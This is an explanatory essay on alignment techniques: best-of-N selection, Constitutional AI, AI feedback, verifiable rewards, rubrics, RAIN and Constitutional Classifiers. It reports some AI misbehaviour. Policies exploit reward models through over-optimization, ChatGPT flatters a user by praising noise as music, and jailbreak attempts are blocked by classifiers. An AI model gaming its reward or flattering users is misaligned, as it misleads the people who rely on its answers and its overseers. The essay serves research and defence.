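Researchers disagree about how well best-of-N uses an imperfect scorer, largely because they disagree about what to measure. In 2025, Audrey Huang and colleagues analyzed the average true reward of the selected answers and found that best-of-N falls short of the best possible method. They proposed a more complicated method that penalizes answers the reference model is unlikely to write. Sriraman and Block (2026) analyzed win rates instead in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* and reached a more favorable conclusion. They also point out that in the 2025 experiments, well-tuned best-of-N mostly outperformed the more complicated method or needed fewer samples.

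The win rate is the chance that a selected answer is truly better than a fresh answer from the reference model, with a tie counting as half a win. Sriraman and Block measure the scorer's error, $\varepsilon$, as roughly the share of pairs from the reference model that it puts in the wrong order. They then compare best-of-N with any better policy $\pi^*$. Up to a constant factor, best-of-N's win rate falls short of that policy's by no more than

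$$N\varepsilon\log\frac1\varepsilon+\mathcal E_M(\pi^*\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad M=\frac{N}{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$$

The term with $N\varepsilon$ is the possible loss from over-optimization, and it grows with N. The other term, $\mathcal E_M$, is the share of $\pi^*$ that is still out of reach, and it shrinks as N grows. It sums the probability that $\pi^*$ gives each answer in excess of M times the answer's reference probability. For example, if the reference model writes an answer 1% of the time and $\pi^*$ writes it 30% of the time, 20 percentage points are out of reach when M is 10, and none are when M is 30.

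A well-tuned N balances the two terms. Sriraman and Block prove that no method limited to drawing and scoring answers can guarantee a result that is better by more than a logarithmic factor. The proof covers the worst case, so another method could still do better on a particular model and scorer.

Their proof also shows when over-optimization becomes dangerous. The true win rate of best-of-N can't be more than $N\varepsilon$ below the win rate the scorer predicts, which is $N/(N+1)$ if there are no ties. If the scorer gets 1% of pairs wrong, best-of-20 has a predicted win rate of 95% and a true win rate of at least 75%. For best-of-50, the guarantee falls to 48%, slightly below the 50% expected without any selection.

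Real scorers are much less accurate than that. Safe RLHF's cost models disagreed with the labelers on about a quarter of comparisons, and at $\varepsilon=25\%$ the guarantee is useless even for best-of-2. Some of that error came from labelers disagreeing with one another, and best-of-N often works well in practice, so the guarantee is probably very pessimistic. But a developer can't use the theorem to choose N for a scorer of ordinary quality.

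Sriraman and Block also propose a simple change that stops extra answers from making the result worse. Software picks at random from the top 1/M of answers instead of returning the single best one. With 1,000 answers and M = 20, it would pick one of the top 50. No answer can then become much more than 20 times as likely as before, however many answers the model writes. A developer still has to choose M, and they expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual choice.

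The focus on win rates makes sense for helpfulness, since reward models learn from comparisons and their scores have no natural units. It is less suitable for safety, because a win rate counts a slightly worse answer and a catastrophic one as the same loss. Sriraman and Block explain that earlier proofs against best-of-N relied on rare answers with extreme rewards, which hardly affect the win rate. In safety, however, rare and extreme failures may matter most. Few developers would want to release a policy that wins 95% of comparisons but helps with a serious crime in the other 5%.

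### Learning the rule and finding a good answer

Sriraman and Block assume the scorer is given. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, from August 2026, also covers how a system learns what counts as a good answer. In its setting, each training example has a prompt, several answers from the reference model and marks showing which are acceptable. The system must learn from these examples to pick an acceptable answer for a new prompt. The method in the proof learns to compare pairs of answers, then runs a tournament among the candidates.

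Whether a finite number of examples is enough depends on how flexible the possible rules are. In a list of three answer pairs, each with one acceptable and one unacceptable answer, there are eight possible combinations of acceptable answers. If the system is considering a rule that fits each of the eight, then learning which answers are acceptable in two pairs doesn't help it identify the acceptable answer in the third. The "alignment dimension" is the largest number of pairs for which the rules fit every possible combination. By the theorem, a system can learn to choose well from finitely many examples if and only if this number is finite.

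The theory covers only rewards of 0 or 1, so it doesn't deal with trade-offs between helpfulness and harm. It does make the limits of a frozen model precise. Suppose that the reference model writes an acceptable answer with probability at least $\gamma$. To have at least one acceptable answer among the candidates with probability $1-\epsilon$, it is enough to draw

$$k\ge\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

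answers. (This $\epsilon$ is the chance of failure, not the scorer's error.) For a 99% chance, 10 draws are enough if half of the model's answers are acceptable. If only 1% are, the formula gives 461, and if only 0.1% are, it gives 4,606. Even then, the scorer still has to recognize the good one, and the more answers the model writes, the more chances there are for a bad answer to fool it.

Fine-tuning can get around this limit. Demonstrations can teach a model to give an answer it would almost never have produced otherwise. Reinforcement learning is more restricted, because it can learn only from answers that the policy generates during training. An answer with a one-in-a-million chance would probably not have appeared among the 256,000 that InstructGPT generated during its reinforcement learning. But training can first make somewhat better answers more common, and the improved policy may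 then generate much better ones. A frozen model can't improve in steps like this, because its weights don't change.

### Choosing between the two routes

Fine-tuning usually takes less total compute than steering at decision time for a model that many people use. A model with 175 billion weights performs about 350 billion operations per token, so a 300-token answer takes about $10^{14}$ operations. Best-of-16 requires 15 extra answers per prompt. The 60 petaflop/s-days that OpenAI used to fine-tune its largest InstructGPT model would generate those extra answers for only about 3.3 million prompts, not counting the compute needed to score them. A popular chatbot would soon receive more prompts than that, but a small company's internal tool might never do so.

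The draws in best-of-N can run at the same time on different machines, so users don't have to wait 16 times as long for 16 draws. Searches like InferenceGuard's are harder to speed up because each block must be generated after the one before.

It is hard to know how either comparison would turn out for the largest models. LARA's comparison with fine-tuning used models with 3 billion weights, and InferenceGuard's experiments used models with 7 billion. Chittepu and colleagues repeated only their calibration test on a larger model with 8 billion weights. A larger model may write good answers more often and so need fewer draws, but each draw also takes more computation.

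Both studies also tested answers to single questions, and agents are harder to steer. An agent that sends emails or deletes files can't carry out 20 versions of a task and keep the safest. Software would have to score each action before the agent takes it, but an action's harm may depend on what the agent does several steps later. InferenceGuard's critic addresses a similar problem in text, but only over 128 tokens.

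Decision-time methods are much easier to adjust. With LARA, a developer who wants a stricter budget can find a new $\lambda$ in minutes, and could use the same model with different budgets for children and adults. Safe RLHF would normally require another training run for each new budget. This advantage applies only when the cost model already covers the harm. If a developer decides to count a new kind of answer as harmful, both methods need an updated cost model, and usually new labels to train it on.

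Both routes may also need new labels even when the rules haven't changed. Fine-tuning moves a policy toward new kinds of answers, so the scorer has to score text unlike its training examples. This is one reason Dai and colleagues collected new labels in each of three rounds. A frozen policy keeps producing the same kinds of answers, so labels on them stay relevant for longer. But best-of-100 returns answers from the top 1%, and a labeler who has seen a handful of answers per prompt will have judged few of those. LARA's scorers were also trained mostly on labels for answers from Alpaca-7B, but had to score answers from Llama and Qwen.

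Tuning N also requires a person or another system to judge a sample of the selected answers. When a scorer is over-optimized, its scores keep rising, so a developer can't tell from them that N has become too large. A steering method that uses no labels while answering a prompt can therefore still need new ones to keep working well.

The routes also need different kinds of access to the model. Fine-tuning needs the weights, or a company that offers fine-tuning as a service. Best-of-N needs only the finished answers, so a developer can use it with a model that another company runs. Guided decoding normally needs the probabilities of possible next tokens, and InferenceGuard's critic needs the model's internal states, which companies seldom share.

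Decision-time steering can help when a developer has a specialist model but lacks the means to retrain it. *ALIGNBEAM*, a 2026 method, mixes the specialist's next-token probabilities with those of a small safety-trained model, and translates between the two when they divide text into different tokens. According to its abstract, retraining "presupposes weights, data, and compute", and fine-tuning a model for a specialist field erodes its earlier safety training. Steering could restore some of the lost safety without retraining.

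But steering protects users only while the steering software is running. Anyone who downloads the model's weights can run the frozen policy without the cost model, and it will answer as it did before steering was added. Safe RLHF trains safety into the weights, so removing it takes further work.

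## Can AI judgments or automatic checks stand in for human labels?

LARA doesn't change the policy's weights, but it uses scorers trained on human labels. Developers can also do the reverse and keep the fine-tuning but get the judgments from a language model or a program that checks answers.

### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic trained a chatbot to be harmless without any human labels about harm. They replaced those labels with short written principles, which they called a constitution. One principle is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

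The process started from a model that Anthropic had trained by RLHF only on human comparisons of helpfulness, so the model tended to help with harmful requests too.

1. The helpful model answers prompts meant to provoke harm. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of these, and a language model generated another 140,335.
2. Software picks one of 16 principles at random and asks the model to criticize its own answer, then to rewrite it. This happens four times for each prompt. In one example, the model first names an app for hacking a neighbor's wifi, then criticizes this as an invasion of privacy, and finally advises against the idea.
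3. Anthropic fine-tunes a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, mixed with the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests.
4. The new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. Another language model, the feedback model, reads both along with a principle and chooses between them.
5. Anthropic trains a reward model on 182,831 of these AI comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.
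6. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as it did for InstructGPT.

People therefore supplied more than 40% of the comparisons in step 5, all of them about helpfulness. Bai and colleagues say their method "partially replaces" RLHF.

The feedback model assigns each answer a probability, and a 70% probability for answer A has the same effect on the reward model as 70% of human labelers picking A. When the feedback model wrote out its reasoning first, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and the trained policy gave more extreme answers. Bai and colleagues got better results by limiting those probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

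Crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful than models trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harm. But the comparison wasn't quite fair, because the human labels had been collected under different instructions from those used in the test. They came from an earlier project in which workers simply chose the more harmless answer, which rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". For the new test, Anthropic told workers to prefer answers that explained why the model objected. The result shows that models can learn a new standard well from AI labels, but we don't know whether they would have learned it better from new human labels.

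AI labels didn't prevent over-optimization either. With too much training, the policy's responses became preachy and described people who had asked hostile questions as "valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

### AI feedback against human feedback

A year later, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google made a fairer comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). They took existing sets of human comparisons and had PaLM 2, a Google language model, label the same kind of pairs. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a small version of PaLM 2. Because the AI labeler tended to favor answers in a particular position, they showed it every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

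Human evaluators compared the trained policies with one another and with the starting model, which had been through supervised fine-tuning only.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback preferred to starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback preferred to starting model | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback preferred to human feedback | 50% | 52% |
| Direct AI scores preferred to starting model | 74% | 66% |

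In a separate test, evaluators rated 88% of answers harmless from the model trained with AI feedback, compared with 76% from the model trained with human feedback and 64% from the starting model.

The direct scores in the table come from a simpler method with no comparisons and no reward model. During reinforcement learning, a language model rates each answer from 1 to 10, and software takes the average of the ratings weighted by their probabilities:

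$$s(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid y,x)$$

If the judge gives a 60% probability to a rating of 7 and 40% to 8, the score is 7.4, which is then rescaled to between −1 and 1. For helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, so the policy improved by training on its own ratings. The judge is a learned scorer that needs no preference labels for the task, from people or AI.

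Lee and colleagues tried up to eleven prompts for the AI labeler on each task and used the ones whose labels best matched several thousand human labels, so their claim that AI feedback "does not depend on human annotation" is slightly too strong. The effect was probably small, since the best prompts improved agreement by less than two percentage points over the plainest one. The best labelers agreed with people on 78% of summaries, 69% of helpfulness comparisons and 72% of harmlessness comparisons. The figure for summaries isn't directly comparable with the 73–77% agreement among people, because Lee and colleagues kept only pairs on which the human labeler was confident.

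On summaries, lower agreement with human labels made the trained policy only slightly worse. The smallest AI labeler agreed with people only 62.7% of the time, yet evaluators preferred the policy trained on its labels to the starting model 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the policy trained on the largest labeler's labels. This may be because many of the smallest labeler's errors were close to random, so they weakened the training signal without biasing it. AI labeling cost less than a tenth as much as human labeling.

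Later work has made the gains from AI feedback look less impressive. Many open chatbots of 2023 learned first from demonstrations by GPT-3.5 and then from comparisons by the stronger GPT-4. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write the demonstrations as well. Supervised learning on these alone matched or beat the two-stage process for every base model they tried, so AI feedback had apparently been making up for weak demonstrations. Their finding is hard to dismiss because they used the same model to give the feedback and grade the results, which should have favored AI feedback.

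Sharma and colleagues' finding doesn't fully explain Google's results, in which a policy improved with a judge no stronger than itself. The tasks and graders were different, and neither study settles how often a stronger judge is necessary. Sharma and colleagues warn against applying their finding to human feedback, because people find it easier to compare answers than to write them, while a language model can write an answer as easily as it can compare two.

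AI feedback can also improve one quality at the expense of another. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which AI feedback made answers more harmless but sometimes less correct. The study therefore recommended combining AI feedback with human feedback. Lee and colleagues had tried such a combination and found it no better than human feedback alone.

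### Answer keys and tests

If a math problem has a known answer, software can check a model's solution without a human or AI judge. *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes two models trained largely on such problems. For the experimental one, R1-Zero, DeepSeek went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without human demonstrations. Software compared the model's final answer with the known one, or ran its code against test cases, and rewarded correct results. It also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format.

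The policy wrote 16 answers to each question. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compared each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more probable and the others less probable. Ignoring the format reward, suppose four of the 16 answers are right and earn 1 point each. The right answers then get an $A_i$ of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every $A_i$ is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

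R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers in training, compared with 256,000 for InstructGPT, and no person rated any of R1-Zero's answers. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek had avoided learned reward models for these problems because it had seen policies exploit such models' mistakes during long training runs.

R1-Zero's output was awkward to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek also built DeepSeek-R1, a model for general use. Its training began with thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, and its rewards came from several sources.

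| Quality | Source of the reward |
|---|---|
| Correct math, code and logic | Known answers and test cases |
| Helpfulness | Reward model trained on 66,000 pairs that DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, had compared |
| Safety | Reward model trained on 106,000 answers marked safe or unsafe under written guidelines |
| Consistent language | Share of words in the intended language |

The final round of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 because longer use could lead the policy to exploit them. The later stages barely changed the AIME score, which ended at 79.8%. On AlpacaEval, where an AI judge rates answers to everyday requests, the score rose from 24.7% for R1-Zero to 87.6% for R1. The model had therefore learned nearly all of its competition mathematics from automatic checks, but little about answering ordinary users. For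 tasks without a reliable check, such as writing, DeepSeek had people create examples for supervised learning and kept reinforcement learning short.

### Why harm is harder to check than arithmetic

People can settle a disagreement about a sum by working it out again, but they may never agree on whether an answer about an illegal protest is harmful. The harm also usually happens outside the text. An explanation of how to pick a lock may help a burglar or someone who has lost a key, and no program can tell which from the answer alone. Word filters are bad at judging harm, as the false alarm about the locksmith showed.

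A check for harm also needs to be paired with a check for helpfulness. As Bai and colleagues point out, an assistant that answered every question with "I don't know" would be harmless but useless. A correctness test doesn't rule out harm, since malicious software can pass all of its tests.

Automatic checks can catch some harms. A program can detect that an agent deleted a file it was told to leave alone, or that an answer contains a customer's phone number. But these checks cover only the cases that somebody anticipated.

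### Rubrics

A rubric breaks a vague quality into separate questions. For a message about chest pain, it might give 0.5 points for advising emergency care, 0.3 for listing the warning signs and 0.2 for not recommending a drug. An answer that does everything except list the signs would get 0.7. In general, the reward is

$$r(x,y)=\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that DeepSeek's kind of reward is the special case with a single criterion, "matches the known answer".

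Rubrics can improve on an answer key even in mathematics, because they can penalize bad reasoning that happens to reach the right result. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) also describes work in which combining answer keys for closed problems with rubrics for open questions worked better than using either alone.

A judge, usually a language model, still has to decide whether an answer meets each criterion. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested language-model judges on research reports and on the work of coding agents. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria the output met and its accuracy on criteria the output failed. People scored 94.5% on the reports and 90.5% on the coding. The best models did well but made noticeably more errors on coding, where a judge has to follow tool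 outputs and project rules through a long record of the agent's actions.

Models can also write the rubrics. In *Writer-R1* (2026), a small model learned to do this from 19,000 examples by a larger model. When three versions of DeepSeek's models revised their writing using the small model's rubrics, the revisions scored at least as well as those based on human-curated rubrics. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) instead trains its rubric writer to predict which of two reports people prefer. An AI judge then assigns the reward using the model's rubrics, but the reward still depends on the human comparisons used to train the rubric writer.

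### Agreement on safety

Several 2026 studies have compared AI safety judgments with human ones. In *EUDAIMONIA*, people and a model decided whether an answer committed a particular violation. In *Chain of Risk*, both graded the severity of safety problems from 1 to 5. *MHSafeEval* had two experts mark replies from an AI counselor as harmful or not. *IndicSafe* asked 18 bilingual labelers to classify answers as safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous, using guidelines that matched GPT-4o's prompt.

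| Study | Agreement between AI and people | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 86.7% | 0.71 |
| *Chain of Risk*, final answers | 86.7% | – |
| *IndicSafe* | – | 0.64 |
| *MHSafeEval* | 77.9–86.8% | 0.33–0.39 |

In *EUDAIMONIA*, people agreed with one another 88.9% of the time, only slightly more often than they agreed with the AI judgments. In *Chain of Risk*, people agreed with the AI judges at least as often as with each other. These checks covered only 90 and 80 items, respectively.

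The percentages for *EUDAIMONIA* and *MHSafeEval* look similar, but the kappas are far apart. Kappa is

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that chance alone would produce. Working backward, chance would produce about 54% agreement in *EUDAIMONIA* and roughly 80% at the top of the range in *MHSafeEval*, probably because both the experts and the model called most of the counselor's replies harmful. The *MHSafeEval* judge also caught more than 91% of the replies that experts considered harmful, but a judge that flagged everything would have caught them all.

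Agreement seems to be lowest where mistakes are hardest to spot. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* found that models detect explicit harms such as violence fairly well but are generally poor at detecting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

These figures come from ordinary samples of answers, so they don't show how well a judge would withstand over-optimization. A judge that matches people 87% of the time still makes many mistakes, and a policy trained on its judgments could learn to exploit them.

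### Fine-tuning in 2026

Developers now routinely use AI judges. In the December lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) describes training in many rounds. In each round, the model writes new answers, a reward model or an AI judge scores them, and developers use the scores for PPO, DPO or rejection sampling. In his Cornell talk a few weeks earlier, Lambert said that modern reinforcement learning relies heavily on AI graders where no automatic check exists.

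He also showed how much computing reinforcement learning now takes compared with pretraining the same model. The InstructGPT figure below comes from Ouyang and colleagues and is based on the number of operations, while the others are based on hours of chip time.

| Model | Reinforcement learning relative to pretraining |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | About 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | About 5% |
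| Beam, from Reflection AI (October 2026) | More than 1.7 times |
| Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines (November 2026) | About 4 times (estimated) |

Measuring by chip time exaggerates the change somewhat, because chips do fewer operations per hour when a model is generating answers than when it is training. But the trend is much too large for that to explain. Lambert also cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining fell from 67% to 7% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing between early 2024 and late 2026, while reinforcement learning and other later training rose from 5% to 55%.

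The evidence that fine-tuning has become more important is strong, but the evidence that human labels have become less important is indirect, because computing budgets don't show how many judgments people made. A company could double its spending on human labels and their share of the training signal would still fall sharply if reinforcement learning grew a hundredfold. Some of the reward models Lambert describes presumably learned from human comparisons too.

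The share of rewards that trace back to a person comparing two answers has probably fallen. R1-Zero shows that the share can be zero for a large training run. Kili Technology reports that DeepSeek's later V4 model uses a reward model that needs less human annotation for tasks that are hard to check, though it still needs data for evaluating answers against rubrics. Kili sells data labeling, so it has little reason to exaggerate the reduction in human annotation.

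This is close to the opposite of LeCun's proposal, which was to keep the human ratings and drop reinforcement learning.

### Almeida's objection to preferences

Diogo Almeida, who worked on InstructGPT and ChatGPT at OpenAI and now runs TypeSafe AI, thinks human preference was the wrong target. In his abstract for *What's Next After RLHF?*, a 2026 Databricks conference session, he calls RLHF "a massive commercial success" but "in many ways also a research failure". He argues that raters prefer confident, fluent and agreeable answers, so training on their choices discourages a model from admitting doubt.

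AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), a written version of another of Almeida's talks, gives the example of someone who sent ChatGPT a recording of fart noises, described it as their own music and asked for feedback. ChatGPT treated it as an eerie atmospheric piece. Almeida argues that this behavior is tolerable in an assistant, because the user is there to notice it, but not in software that approves refunds with nobody watching.

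The anecdote illustrates his argument but doesn't show how common the problem is. AI Engineer adds that InstructGPT made things up less often than the original GPT-3, so training on preferences doesn't always make a model less truthful.

Almeida wants to keep reinforcement-learning training but change its target. TypeSafe calls its method reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions. A model is calibrated if events to which it assigns an 80% probability happen about 80% of the time. The talk didn't cover how the method works, but a standard way to reward calibration is to set the reward to the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to what happened. For an event that happens 80% of the time, a model that assigns it 80% averages −0.50, while one that assigns it 99% averages −0.93, so overconfidence lowers the reward. Calculating this reward requires a record of what happened, which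 for refunds means someone must have decided which ones were right.

### The human part of AI judgments

AI judges and automatic checks still depend on people in several ways:

- **Principles and rubrics.** Bai and colleagues say they chose their principles in a "fairly ad hoc and iterative way". When the policy became preachy, they changed the wording.
- **The judge's own training.** GPT-4, the judge in many studies, had itself been through RLHF. Human feedback can also arrive by accident. DeepSeek found many answers by OpenAI models among the web pages it used for pretraining.
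- **Tasks and answers.** DeepSeek credits R1-Zero's success to hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computing. People had to choose the questions and decide what would count as a correct answer.
- **Checking the results.** Anthropic collected more than 18,000 human comparisons to evaluate 24 versions of its models, and Lee and colleagues also relied on human evaluators.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes AI labeling as a tradeoff. Developers spend less on labeling but depend more on the principles they write and on whatever the AI labeler learned in training.

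AI feedback can be read as indirect human feedback, and Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, gives this reading some support. He argues that labelers can play three roles: extending the designers' judgment to new cases, providing independent evidence, or exercising authority as representatives of the public. InstructGPT's labelers mainly extended the judgment of OpenAI's researchers. In Constitutional AI, designers write principles specific enough to contain some of their preferences, and the model draws on its training text to apply them. An instruction to human labelers such as "avoid harmfulness" contains much less of what the designers want. By this account, Constitutional AI removes the labelers and may give the designers more control.

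The case for calling it a real replacement is that nobody looked at the 182,831 pairs. The feedback model could make a choice that no person involved would have made, and it could relabel the whole set overnight after a change to one sentence. The case is stronger for R1-Zero because its main reward doesn't depend on any opinion about the answer.

A scorer still depends on human feedback, however indirectly, if different human ratings would have changed its scores. This is true of an AI judge trained with RLHF, but not of a program that checks a sum against an answer key. A feedback model that has only been pretrained falls in between, because people wrote the text it learned from, but few of them were rating a chatbot.

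High agreement between AI and human labels matters if the labelers' role is to extend the designers' judgment or provide evidence, but much less if it is to represent the public. Coyne compares a group of representatives to a small legislature, whose decisions count because of who made them, so a model that predicted every vote correctly would still not be entitled to vote. In Collective Constitutional AI, a variant of Constitutional AI, an outside group chosen to be representative writes the principles, and a model applies them to each answer.

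## Can human labels and fine-tuning both be dropped?

Anthropic and Google replaced human labels with AI judgments, and DeepSeek used answer keys, but all three still fine-tuned the policy. Dropping both means leaving the policy's weights unchanged and getting judgments from something other than human labelers. RAIN, in which a frozen model checks its own text, comes closest. Other attempts include classifiers built from written rules, a filter that learns from simulated failures, and LeCun's proposed system, which would minimize built-in cost functions.

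### A frozen model that checks its own text

RAIN, which Li and colleagues published in 2023, builds an answer one fragment at a time. Before adding a fragment, software explores where the options might lead:

1. The frozen model writes several possible fragments, and software picks one to explore.
2. The same model reads the text so far and answers a multiple-choice question about whether the response is harmful. "Harmless" scores +1 and "harmful" −1. Software asks twice with the options swapped, in case the model favors one letter, and averages the results.
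3. Software includes this score in the running average of every fragment that led to the text. It also adjusts the averages of alternatives with a similar meaning.
4. The model writes some continuations of the explored fragment, and software goes back to the beginning to explore again.
5. When the most explored fragment has a high enough average, or the software runs out of attempts, that fragment becomes part of the answer.

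To choose what to explore, software looks for the fragment with the highest value of

$$v+c\,p\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

Here $v$ is the fragment's average score, $p$ is its probability under the model, $n$ is how many times the software has explored it, and $N$ is the sum of $n$ over all the alternatives. Li and colleagues set $c$ to 2. Suppose the model gives "To rob" a probability of 60% and "Robbing is" 30%. If the software has explored "To rob" once and it scored −1, its value is −1 + 0.6, or −0.4. "Robbing is" has no score yet, so its value is 0 + 0.6, or 0.6, and the software explores it next.

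Li and colleagues tested RAIN on sensitive questions from an Anthropic dataset, with GPT-4 grading the answers. They also had each model write 500 complete answers and pick the best one itself.

| Model | Harmless, one answer | Harmless, best of 500 | Harmless, RAIN | Accuracy of the model's own judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 64.4% | 64.4% | 69.3% | 52% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 81.2% | 81.7% | 86.6% | 52% |
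| LLaMA 30B | 82.2% | 88.1% | 97.0% | 81% |

With the 30B model, RAIN took about four times as long as ordinary generation, but far less time than generating 500 answers. The 7B models judged harm barely better than chance, which explains why picking from 500 answers hardly helped them. RAIN still raised their scores by about five points, perhaps because it averages many judgments of each fragment, so a small advantage over chance can add up. The largest model, LLaMA-2 70B, judged harm with 98% accuracy.

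GPT-4 graded the answers and served as the standard for accuracy, but human ratings also support the main result. Ten people rated answers from LLaMA-2 13B and found 89.5% harmless without RAIN and 96.6% with it. GPT-4's figures for the same comparison were 91.1% and 98.3%.

The models in these tests were base models, which Meta had pretrained but not trained on human preferences, so the harmlessness results show a frozen model improving its answers without preference labels at any stage. RAIN also raised the share of truthful and informative answers from LLaMA-2-chat 13B, from 68.5% to 72.8%, but that model had been through RLHF. Most of today's chatbots have also had preference training, so a developer who used RAIN with one would usually still depend on that training for the judge.

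The question in step 2 gives no definition of "harmful", so the model has to rely on how people used the word in its pretraining text. Li and colleagues could change the goal by changing the question. When they asked for positive movie reviews instead, the share of positive reviews from LLaMA 7B rose from 62% to 82%.

Strictly speaking, RAIN uses some human labels. It uses Sentence-BERT to compare the meanings of fragments, and that model was trained partly on people's judgments of whether one sentence follows from another. These labels are not about harm, and RAIN works nearly as well without the comparison.

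Li and colleagues suggest that developers could avoid the extra time per answer by generating answers with RAIN and fine-tuning the model on them. This would still need no preference labels, but it would change the model's weights.

### Classifiers built from written rules

A one-line question leaves the definition of harm to the model. Anthropic instead wrote detailed rules and trained separate models to apply them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Mrinank Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one classifier checks the user's prompt and another checks the answer as the policy generates it, and either can stop the exchange. The rules are used to train only the classifiers, so the policy's weights stay the same, whereas Constitutional AI used its written principles to train the policy itself.

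To build the classifiers, Anthropic took these steps:

1. People wrote lists of allowed and forbidden content. In the rules on chemical weapons, for example, explaining high-school chemistry is allowed and acquiring restricted chemicals is forbidden.
2. A language model without harmlessness training wrote questions in every category, followed by harmful and harmless answers.
3. Software made the examples more varied by translating and paraphrasing them, among other changes.
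4. Anthropic fine-tuned language models on the results, together with harmless text that it had collected from contractors.

The label on each generated example comes from the instructions that produced it, so nobody has to judge whether the example is harmful. However, human preferences may still have had some influence through the model in step 2. Anthropic had trained the helpful model for Constitutional AI on human comparisons.

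Like guided decoding, the answer classifier has to score unfinished text, estimating from each beginning whether the complete answer will be harmful. This causes a problem in training when two answers share a harmless opening and only one becomes harmful later. Each label covers a whole answer, so ordinary training pushes the score of the shared opening toward 50%.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, deal with this by giving each position in the text a weight:

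$$w_t=\frac{e^{z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s}e^{z_s/\tau}}$$

where $z_t$ is the classifier's score at position $t$, with positive numbers meaning harmful, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favor high scores. Suppose $\tau$ is 1 and a harmful answer has just two positions, a harmless opening that scores −3 and a harmful part that scores 2. The opening gets a weight of 0.7% and the harmful part 99.3%, so training hardly penalizes the low score on the opening. In a harmless answer, the same formula puts most of the weight on whichever position came closest to a false alarm.

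This classifier is a probe, a simple formula applied to the policy's internal states. Running it takes almost no extra compute because the policy has already computed those states. Its training labels came from another classifier that Anthropic had built from the rules, so people are several steps removed from any particular label.

### Refusals, costs and revised rules

In a test on 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's chat service, the 2025 classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also added 23.7% to the computing needed to answer. Cunningham and colleagues later compared four designs and measured each one's extra computing as a share of what the 2025 design needed.

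| Design | Extra computing | Queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers (the 2025 design) | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the prompt and answer together | 150% | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, with a larger one for suspicious cases | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| A probe, with a larger classifier for suspicious cases | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final design adds about 1% in compute, which fits these figures, since 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%. The 87% drop in refusals it reports, from 0.38% to 0.05%, overstates the improvement from the new design. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the 2025 design, it refused only 0.073% of queries, so the final design reduced refusals by about a third. The two designs in between refused even fewer queries.

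Much of the difference between 0.38% and 0.073% probably came from the rules and thresholds. A lower threshold blocks more harmful answers but also more harmless ones, so people have to decide how many mistakes of each kind to accept. Sharma and colleagues, for instance, let the false-alarm rate rise by at most half a percentage point on one set of ordinary conversations.

In an automated test of attempts to get information about chemical weapons, Sharma and colleagues found that Claude's safety training alone blocked 14% of the attempts, and adding the classifiers raised this to 95%. Claude kept its safety training in both cases, so the result shows only that classifiers can add to safety fine-tuning. A model without that fine-tuning would also need to behave well on the many subjects that the rules don't cover.

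Anthropic extended the approach in June 2026, when it launched two products built on the same model. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of approved users, had some of these safeguards removed. The two products can therefore respond differently to the same request even though the policy's weights are the same.

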